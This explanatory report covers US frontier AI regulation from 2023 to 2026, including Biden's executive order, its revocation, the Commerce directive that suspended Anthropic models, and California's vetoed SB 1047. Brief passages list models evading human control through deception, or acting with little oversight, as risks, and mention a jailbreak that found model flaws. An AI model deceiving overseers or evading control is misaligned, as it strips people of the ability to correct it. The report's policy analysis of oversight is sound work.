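# US frontier AI legislation from 2023 to 2026 and whether binding regulation can be had

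## What is the claim, and when would regulation count as available?

Frontier AI regulation is law aimed at the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States, these include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The federal government began to write rules for them in October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. Since then, California and New York have enacted statutes on frontier models, opponents have tried to block such state laws, and Congress has considered bills but passed none.

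Some people argue that a company racing against rivals cannot reliably restrain itself, and that only binding law can reliably restrain it. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to work on legislation and to discount companies' promises. Whether that work is worthwhile also depends on whether such law can be obtained.

### Who has made the claim

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley came to the claim after trying to restrain a frontier developer as members of its board. In November 2023 they and two colleagues on the OpenAI board voted to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman. Perrigo (2024), in *Helen Toner*, reports that Altman's allies, Microsoft and most of the staff, whose shares seemed likely to lose most or all of their value, pressed for his return, and that he was reinstated five days later. Toner and McCauley left the board. In an essay for *The Economist*, which Anderson (2024), in *Ex-OpenAI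 Board Members*, dates to 26 May 2024, they concluded that without external oversight "this kind of self-regulation will end up unenforceable", even with the best of intentions. OpenAI's new directors rejected Toner's account of events at the company and cited an independent review that had cleared Altman. Whichever account is right, the board had the formal right to dismiss its chief executive but could not make the dismissal last. This is still a single episode, at a company with an unusual structure.

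Altman himself had asked for regulation a year earlier. On 16 May 2023 he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that government intervention would be "critical" as models grew more powerful, and he suggested licences and tests for models above a threshold of capability (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). His version was milder than Toner and McCauley's because he added that companies had their own responsibility "no matter what Congress does". In October 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times column *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026), he argued for a "lighter touch regulatory stance", saying the world should accept some bad events in return for the benefits.

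Among people who run a frontier developer, Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the claim most strongly. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted him on the "incredible amount of commercial pressure" his company is under. Two months later, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the race between companies would make it ever harder to attend to the danger of models acting outside human control, and that "I believe the only solution is legislation". In context, his claim was the narrower one that legislation is needed because some companies will neglect three defences they can build themselves: better training, tools for inspecting a model's inner workings, and monitoring. He went further in June 2026, when *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block a model's release, much like the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) power over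 aircraft. By November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) was proposing principles for AI legislation.

OpenAI has moved the same way, at least in its public statements. MLex's *OpenAI says democratic governments need to determine AI safeguards* (2026) quotes a June company statement that governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules. On 9 September its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". Proponents outside the industry include Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, and the political communication scholar David Karpf. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler argued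 in September against relying on self-regulation.

This agreement is more limited than it looks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the plans that three chief executives had put forward by July. Only Amodei's plan would let the government block a release from the start, through a federal agency. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred a standards body funded by industry and overseen by government, whose reviews would be voluntary at first. Altman proposed an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify countries and companies.

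### The argument and its missing premise

In its strongest form the argument runs:

1. Frontier developers compete for customers and capital, and their investors expect returns, so a limit that one company accepts voluntarily gives way once it becomes expensive.
2. Law binds all rivals at once, so no company loses ground by obeying.
3. Therefore anyone who wants dependable limits on frontier developers should rely on law.

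The opening premise rests on the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the industry in July 2026. Suppose two developers can each slow down or press on. If both slow down, both are safer and neither falls behind. If only one does, it loses customers and investors while its rival continues to create the danger. Pressing on is therefore the better choice for each company whatever the other does, so both press on, although both would have preferred to slow down together. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) likewise warned of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives".

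A statute changes the choice by penalizing companies that press on. If a company gains *g* by breaking a rule, the state punishes a breach with probability *q*, and the penalty is *F*, then obeying is more profitable when *q* × *F* is greater than *g*. If a breach is worth $100 million to the company and the state punishes one breach in ten, the fine has to exceed $1 billion. This calculation leaves out reputation, lawsuits and the habit of obeying the law, all of which encourage compliance. But it shows why a statute with small fines or an idle enforcer can leave the dilemma almost as it was.

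Both premises are open to dispute. Against the first, Amodei has long maintained that companies can come to compete on safety, in a "race to the top". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his example, in which recruits who chose Anthropic tell the companies they turned down which of its practices persuaded them, and those companies grow interested in the practice. Mowshowitz grants that this happens but replies that the same strategy also draws everyone into a faster race for capability. Developers have sometimes paused work unprompted and sometimes withdrawn pledges, so the premise holds as a tendency at most.

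On the second point, a law binds only within its jurisdiction. Amodei's September essay, as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, claims only that regulation of all *US* frontier companies covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Lehane concedes that models and expertise move across borders and that compatible international standards will be necessary. Khan's *Slippery slop* points out that product liability, negligence and consumer protection law already apply to AI companies, and that several judges have let suits on these grounds go forward. So even if only law can bind AI companies, some law already does, without an AI statute. But liability suits mostly follow an injury, and the proponents want rules that prevent injuries.

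Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the required law is obtainable, meaning that legislators will pass it, later governments and courts will let it stand, and somebody will enforce it in time. Khan's own essay gives reasons to doubt this. She wants Congress to legislate, but she writes that money in politics now stops even popular, bipartisan measures, that judges regularly strike down economic regulation, and that the executive branch has stopped enforcing laws against wealthy interests. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Dick Durbin observed that the Senate's founders had designed it to slow things down.

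Two propositions thus need separate evidence. "Only law can bind" compares instruments, and can be tested by whether companies keep promises that go against their commercial interest when no law compels them. "Law will be there to bind" is a political forecast, and vetoes, repeals and stalled bills count against it. A long run of defeats for frontier bills would not make voluntary pledges more reliable. If only law can bind and no such law is available, frontier developers go unbound, and the sensible course may be to work on the obstacles to law, or to look for the best substitute and expect less of it.

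### Orders, statutes, vetoes and preemption

Whether a rule lasts depends a good deal on who made it. An executive order is a president's written instruction to the federal government. It can appear quickly because it needs no vote in Congress, but it can place duties on private companies only where the Constitution or existing statutes already give the president the power to do so. The next president can revoke it with a signature. A statute must pass both chambers, and in the Senate most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to reach a final vote. Once in force, a statute lasts until legislators repeal it, a court strikes it down or it expires.

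In California and New York, the governor can veto a bill that both houses have passed. Overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote of the members of each house, which rarely happens, so one official can stop a bill that large majorities support. The veto matters even when the governor doesn't use it, because sponsors who fear one often weaken their bills beforehand.

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute prevails over a state one when Congress says so expressly or a court finds that the two conflict. A president ordinarily cannot override state law alone, but he can have federal lawyers sue a state. Floor preemption removes weaker state laws and leaves stricter ones standing, while broader versions remove both. A moratorium bans states from making or enforcing AI laws for a fixed number of years, and Congress can impose one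 without creating any federal rule to replace those laws. Developers disagree less about having a federal law than about what it should do to state laws. On Mowshowitz's reading, Amodei offers his principles as a floor and opposes broad preemption. Lehane favours what he calls "reverse federalism", in which states converge on common safeguards and Congress later writes them into national law.

### Why the laws count computing operations

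A statute on frontier AI also has to define whom it covers. Most of the American laws and bills do so by the amount of computation used to train a model, usually with a threshold of 10^26 operations. A company that trains models above the threshold is a frontier developer. Universities and small companies do not come near it. A leading AI chip of 2023 performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, so a single chip would need more than 3,000 years to reach the threshold, and 100,000 chips running at full speed would need about twelve days.

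Computation appeals to legislators because a developer can calculate it before training starts, and so knows in advance whether the law applies. It also tracks ability to some degree. Amodei cites a decade of evidence for "scaling laws", the pattern that models improve as computing power grows. But better training methods can produce a dangerous model with less computation, and a threshold fixed in a statute stays the same when that happens. Altman suggested regulating by capability instead in 2023, and Lehane proposes it now, whereas Amodei's plan of June 2026 keeps a computing threshold. A capability test targets the danger itself, but somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law covers it.

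The state laws also consider size, placing the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million. This is meant to spare small firms, but according to an analysis in Lawfare, startups dispute whether such exemptions free them from higher compliance costs.

### Five conditions

Regulation counts as available if binding law exists in practice and has enough force to matter. This depends on five conditions, each of which can be put as a question.

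A bill meets the *enactment* test only if it becomes law. Hearings, endorsements and votes in one chamber do not count. This test is crude, but much of the optimism about AI law rests on company statements of support, and a company can support regulation for years without a statute passing.

The content test is whether a law requires anything the developer would not do anyway, including in years when it is under pressure. The Los Angeles Times column suggests that AI companies welcome only regulation of their own design, and a developer's support for a bill may indeed be a sign that the bill would require little change from it. Amodei describes transparency legislation as a way to require every frontier company to make the disclosures that Anthropic already makes. Such a law would add little for Anthropic on the day it takes effect, though it would add a lot for a secretive rival. It may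 matter later for Anthropic too, since a company can drop a voluntary practice when pressure rises but cannot lawfully drop a statutory duty.

Regulation is durable if it survives attempts to revoke it, preempt it or strike it down in court. Executive orders are most exposed to revocation and state statutes to preemption, while a court may find any law unconstitutional. A law can also remain in force after amendments have removed its stricter parts.

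Application means that a law covers real events and that someone enforces it. A statute can miss an incident because its definitions are too narrow, or cover the incident and still have no effect because the responsible agency does nothing. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises the problem of enforcement in response to Amodei's comparison of independent monitors inside AI companies with bank supervisors. He argues that bank supervisors have an effect because they are backed by serious government penalties. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 creates no legal requirement, imposes no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*.

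One question is whether regulation would arrive before the danger does, and history is discouraging. The Los Angeles Times column gives three examples. A court in effect ended hydraulic gold mining in California in 1884, after the mining had devastated the Sacramento Valley. The Securities and Exchange Commission was created in 1934, five years after the stock market crash. Coal dust came under federal oversight only in 1969, although doctors had known about black lung since the mid-nineteenth century. These measures still prevented later harm because the same dangers kept recurring, but that is less comforting where a single event could be catastrophic. Amodei adds that AI may go from an amusing toy to something like a "country of geniuses" in the years that Congress can take to pass a law.

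Failing any one condition can undo success on the others, and meeting one can make another harder to meet. Stricter rules are harder to enact, and legislators who rush are more likely to target the wrong thing.

### The case against early statutes

Some people, including Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, think that the haste itself does the damage. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (October 2026), Londoño welcomed the White House accord and warned that rules written in advance risk being too prescriptive and harming innovation. He prefers public commitments by companies, which the FTC could enforce. The American Conservative argues instead that heavy rules would stifle new companies, while wealthy incumbents such as Anthropic would absorb the cost.

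Proponents of regulation have conceded part of this. Amodei describes the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He thinks that laws drafted in 2023 and 2024 ran a high risk of imposing pointless compliance work while missing the most important dangers. In January 2026 he was still warning that prescriptive tests could become "safety theater" and provoke a backlash. He proposed requiring disclosure first and adding binding limits once there was enough evidence, and by June he thought there was. Lehane takes a harder line, arguing that waiting too long is now a greater risk than an imperfect first step.

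If Londoño is right, a veto or a stalled bill is sometimes a good result, and a count of enacted statutes measures the wrong thing. His objection is strongest against detailed technical mandates and weaker against duties to disclose and report, which don't commit a company to a particular method. His alternative also depends on law more than it first appears to. The FTC can act against a broken public promise because a statute forbids deceptive business practices, but it can enforce only what the company chose to promise. It has very little to enforce if a developer promises little or rewrites its promise before breaking it.

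## What did the 2023 executive order require, and what survived its revocation?

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would test new models for dangerous abilities before release. They had no legal duty to keep the promise or to share the results with the government. Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, made part of this compulsory for a time.

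Most of the order, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), instructs federal agencies on matters from privacy to hiring. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, its entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, classes it as applying mainly to government. The duties on developers are in section 4.2.

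### Who had to report, and what

Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown it intended to. The term meant a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

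Each company had to report, on an ongoing basis:

- its current and planned training of such models, and how it protected the training process against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done to reduce the risks.

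The tests were to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Until NIST issued it, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using models to influence events, and self-replication. But section 4.2 did not require anyone to run tests, so a company that ran few tests had few results to report. The section also did not define an unacceptable result or allow the department to delay a release.

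Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total power.

Biden added provisional computing thresholds for use until the department set its own. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, presumably because biological models are much smaller and can be dangerous at that size. Companies also had to report any computing cluster whose machines sat in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would pass the biological threshold in about 17 minutes. Outside estimates put the largest models of 2023 below 10^26 operations, so at first the order mostly covered models that companies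 were planning.

### Could a law from 1950 carry the duty?

Biden had no AI statute to rely on, so he used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents steer industry towards military needs. The act is best known for letting the government put its own orders ahead of those of a company's other customers, but Section 705 also lets the president demand information from any person where this is necessary or appropriate for administering the act. The Commerce Department had long used this power to survey defence suppliers. Wilful refusal to answer is a crime, with a maximum fine of $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine is too small to matter to a frontier developer, though the risk of prosecution might have worried its executives.

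Lawyers and politicians disputed whether this power covered AI. The argument that it did rests on its broad wording and the armed forces' growing use of commercial AI. To judge whether the supply is reliable, officials need to know who is building models and how well they protect them. The order follows this reasoning, presenting the reports as a way to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI".

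Opponents could argue that a survey is meant to establish what industry can supply, whereas this reporting duty was continuous, covered companies with no defence contract and extended to self-replication, which has little to do with military supply. They could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects clear authority from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. The government could reply that it was only asking for information and left companies free to train and release what they liked. That was probably a decent defence of a reporting duty, but would have been a poor one for licensing. No court had ruled on the question when the order was revoked.

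Biden also told the department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. This related duty needed a different statute, and he based it on the national emergency over malicious cyber activity in his message to Congress, *House Document 118-75*.

### What the government carried out

On 29 January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had used the Defense Production Act to require reports on the most powerful AI systems and on large computing clusters. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, ran a pilot survey of developers that year. Answers given under the act are generally confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies replied or how fully.

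The Bureau of Industry and Security tried to make this reporting routine with a rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which it proposed on 11 September 2024, more than ten months after the order. As the law firm Akin explains in *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, companies would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months and then answered follow-up questions. The threshold for models stayed at 10^26 operations, while the threshold for clusters rose to network links of 300 gigabits per second. The reports would have covered cybersecurity and red-teaming results, according to WorldECR's *Commerce proposes new rules to monitor advanced AI capabilities* (2024). The bureau accepted comments until 11 October 2024 but had issued no final rule when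 the presidency changed hands in January 2025.

Testing by the government was voluntary from the start. In November 2023 the administration announced an AI Safety Institute within NIST, and in August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after release, but did not provide for public disclosure of the testing or cover other frontier developers. They also gave NIST no power to stop a release.

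### The revocation

The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order. Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, through Executive Order 14148, which also rescinded many of Biden's other orders. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the aim of American dominance in AI. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites Executive Order 14179 as the start of the administration's AI policy.

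Revocation ended the order's direction to collect reports from developers and cluster owners. It also removed much of the legal basis for the proposed quarterly reporting rule. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains that the bureau had issued the proposal mainly under the order and the Defense Production Act.

None of what survived had ever bound a developer. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that predates the order, remained available. The AI Safety Institute stayed at NIST, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's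 In A Name?* (2026) notes that Trump's order places no obligations on private parties.

The centre's work continued through these name changes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a test of 600 chemistry questions that the centre developed with the company Scale AI under a partnership announced in February 2025. The questions cover knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses, and Scale has tested about 30 frontier models on them. The Congressional Research Service does see a shift in emphasis from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattack.

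The order's binding part operated for just under twelve months at most, and partly through a pilot survey. A final regulation would have taken longer to repeal, because an agency normally has to propose the repeal and invite comments. But Biden's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 suggests that this would have offered little protection. That rule extended export controls to model weights, and according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Trump administration adopted a policy of not enforcing it.

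The order's requirements were also modest. Companies had to tell the government things they already knew, including the results of tests that most of them had already promised to run. The order mainly added advance notice of training plans and a duty to report for companies that might have preferred to say nothing. No developer is publicly known to have delayed, changed or cancelled a model because of it. This is only weak evidence that the order had no effect, because the reports were confidential and, by outside estimates, few if any models released in those months had crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations. A company that expects to disclose its results may also test more carefully without saying so. The threshold outlasted the reporting duty because state legislators used it in their own bills.

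### Federal action since January 2025

None of Trump's orders up to early December 2026 put a general reporting or testing duty on frontier developers. The text of his December 2025 order against state AI laws came closest. In it he told the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard, but the order created no duty for companies.

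Trump returned to testing before release in Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The National Security Agency was to set a classified benchmark for deciding which models had cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and section 3(c) provides that nothing in this part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, but the White House dropped it after the industry complained of overregulation, according to Defense One (2026). Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) reported that officials declared the framework final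 on 3 August without disclosing the document, the measures they would use or a starting date. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so outsiders could not check what the companies had been asked to do.

Yet on 12 June, ten days after the administration signed this voluntary order, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States, could use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a method of getting round a model's safeguards, and that the flaws found with it were minor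 and other public models could also find them.

Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick warned that he could reimpose the restrictions if the company did not meet these commitments. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request.

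Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity is the nearest thing to a federal reporting duty on a frontier developer since Biden's order ended. It binds only Anthropic, which accepted it to get its products back on sale. The directive's legal basis is also uncertain. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and a bill pending in Congress would give it the power over remote access that it assumed it already had when it issued the letter. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive set aside. The department's under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the directive and that none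 had needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

The executive branch can act faster and with more force than Biden's order did. A president who opposes AI regulation stopped the release of a frontier model within hours, and in this case the developer plainly did change what it was doing. But he did it through an unpublished letter to a single company, and the official who imposed the controls could withdraw them at will. Anthropic, which wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, objected that such a power should rest on a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) suggests that without broader safety rules the department may have only such private, one-off directives to use.

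The FTC also has some power to compel disclosure. Its investigation of several AI companies should produce executive testimony and internal documents, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), but it falls under existing consumer law and sets no standing duty to test or report. On 3 December 2026, officials met the companies that had signed the voluntary White House accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the month.

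## Why did California's SB 1047 pass the legislature and still fail?

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, on 7 February 2024, while the Commerce Department was working out how to survey developers under Biden's order. The bill would have created duties that a new president could not cancel by executive order. Both chambers passed it in the last week of August. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September, a day before his deadline.

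Biden's order had only asked developers for information. SB 1047 would have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and would have let California's attorney general sue them.

### What the bill required

The text that reached Newsom, the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". Until 2027, these were models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order, where the computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model, meaning trained it further, took on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. When the Assembly voted, no existing model had reached the $100 million threshold, according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large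 AI models*.

The bill's central duty was for developers to take reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, to keep a model from causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other grave harms of comparable severity also counted. Developers were not responsible for harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

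The bill required a developer to adopt and publish a written safety and security protocol before training began, redacting only what public safety, trade secrets or confidentiality required. The protocol had to set out how the developer would test for dangerous abilities and when it would shut a model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check compliance. The developer could choose its own tests and limits but had to follow them as written.

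The developer also had to be able to promptly shut down training and every copy of the model under its control. The limit to copies under its control mattered to companies that publish their model weights, because they cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, record its tests so that others could repeat them, and put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model and could use it internally only for training, evaluation and legal compliance. The developer made this judgement without needing official approval, but would have had to defend it if the attorney general disagreed.

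From January 2026, the bill would also have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours and run an anonymous internal channel for complaints. They could not have stopped employees, contractors or unpaid advisers from taking concerns to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner, or punished them for doing so.

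The attorney general could ask a court to stop any violation, whether or not it had done harm. The main fines applied only if a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. They were capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the caps would be $10 million and $30 million. On a simple calculation, if the state fined one breach in ten, a $10 million fine would deter only breaches that gained the developer less than $1 million. Most of the bill's force therefore lay in court orders and in damages, which had no such cap.

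### What changed over the summer

The July version of the bill was stricter. It would have required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, let the state seek large penalties before anyone was hurt, and created a Frontier Model Division to issue safety guidance. Anthropic (2024) singled out these features on 23 July, when it told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill if legislators made all its proposed changes, and might or might not if they made only some.

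Anthropic wanted the state to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes and leave them free to decide how to prevent them. It argued that nobody yet knew the best methods, and cited its own Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind, which had turned out to contain many ambiguities when the company first applied it to a product. Officials who set standards at that stage might have set the wrong ones.

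The committee passed the bill in mid-August with amendments meant to make it more palatable to Silicon Valley (Los Angeles Times, 2024). The final text met some of Anthropic's requests more fully than others.

| Anthropic's request | Final text |
|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing or dishonest protocols and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly met: the main fines required harm or an imminent threat, but court orders remained available for any violation |
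| Count the quality of a company's protocol when judging whether it took reasonable care | Met |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Met, but the Government Operations Agency took over some of its powers and a Board of Frontier Models remained |
| Drop rules on uniform pricing for computing and models | Met |
| Drop the duty of cloud operators to check large customers | Not met |
| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Not met |
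| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Not met: the limit stayed at 72 hours |

The limit on fines weakened the bill most. Under the July version, the state could have penalized a company for a careless protocol. Under the final version, the company risked a court order but no large fine until harm had occurred or was imminent. This approach is reasonable for accidents that a company can pay for afterwards, but it works less well for a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns, and a fine cannot deter a firm that expects to be bankrupt anyway.

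Not all the changes favoured the industry. Earlier in the summer, the California State Assembly's privacy committee had proposed removing a "limited duty exemption", which excused some models from most of the requirements, and starting audits in 2028. The final bill dropped the exemption and set audits to begin in 2026.

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the new version of the bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal. The letter said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was not certain of this. Wiener had conceded a good deal, but the letter stopped short of endorsing the bill.

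The concessions didn't win over the other large developers, and opposition in the legislature grew. The Senate had passed the stricter version 32 to 1 on 21 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047*. Ghaffary (2024) reported that the Assembly passed the amended bill 41 to 9 on the evening of 28 August, with the minimum number of votes needed in the 80-seat chamber. The Senate approved the amendments the next day. Wikipedia's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the final counts as 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, while *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives the Assembly count as 49 to 15. Such differences are common because California legislators may add or change votes after the roll call if the result stays the same.

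### Who wanted the veto, and who did not

OpenAI objected mainly to a state, rather than the federal government, regulating AI. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August that it shared the aim of safe development, but that weapons risks were a national security matter for federal agencies, which had the expertise. It warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). Anthropic wrote to Newsom the same day, agreeing that these risks might in theory be best handled federally but doubting that Congress would act in time, and Congress had still passed no frontier statute more than two years later.

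Google and Meta also opposed the bill, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Meta had particular reason to worry because it published the weights of its leading models and could not supervise what others did with them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and weaken American leadership in AI.

Trade associations objected to the bill's text, though not always accurately. In its request for a veto, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) criticized "unrealistic guarantees" and liability "regardless of culpability". By then the bill required reasonable care, which is a test of culpability, and the phrase about guarantees fits the July version better. The Chamber's complaint about the customer checks was accurate, and Anthropic had made the same one. A coalition letter published by the trade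 group NetChoice (2024) disagreed more fundamentally, arguing that the law should punish people who misuse a model and leave those who build one alone.

The most unusual opponents were eight Democratic members of Congress from California, who asked Newsom on 15 August to veto the bill before the Assembly had passed it. They were Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They argued that developers could not completely control what users did with open-source software (Roll Call, 2024). Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed the bill. Newsom, a Democrat himself, could dismiss criticism from companies more easily than criticism from his own party's delegation.

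Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) set out the fullest case against the bill four days later, after the amendments. They said that AI safety tests and standards were too undeveloped to support a restrictive law, and that controls on the physical materials for weapons would do more good. They also argued that if a developer published a model in another state, Californians would still download it. They worried that fear of liability would push companies away from open models and entrench the largest firms. But they supported the whistleblower protections, the public reporting and CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the bill would have set up.

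SB 1047's definition of a developer was not limited to companies based in California, so moving the head office to another state would not have been an obvious way to escape the law. But enforcing it against a company with no business in California would have been much harder. The argument that developers could avoid the law by leaving is therefore only partly right.

The supporters were a more varied group. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, backed the bill. Elon Musk, who owns the developer xAI, cautiously backed it too. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Action California and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. Some Republicans voted for it, including Assemblymember Devon Mathis, who said it was time for big technology companies to play by "some kind of a rule".

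The polls are weak evidence for either side. After the veto, Senator Scott Wiener's office claimed "overwhelming, bipartisan support" among the public in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, but gave no figures. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, had found roughly 60 to 70 percent of Californians in favour in surveys that summer. Its questions described a law requiring safety tests and making companies liable if they failed to take proper precautions, which few people would oppose. A survey for the Chamber of Commerce found 46 percent against and 28 percent in favour. The pollsters had first told respondents that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars for not following the orders of "state bureaucrats", although the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Most respondents probably knew little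 about the bill beyond the pollsters' description. The results suggest that voters liked the idea of safety testing, but not that they would hold a veto against the governor.

### The veto message

Newsom supported state regulation of AI even though he vetoed SB 1047. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act, and that the state could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe. He wanted safety protocols and enforceable penalties, and said he was rejecting only the bill's approach to getting them.

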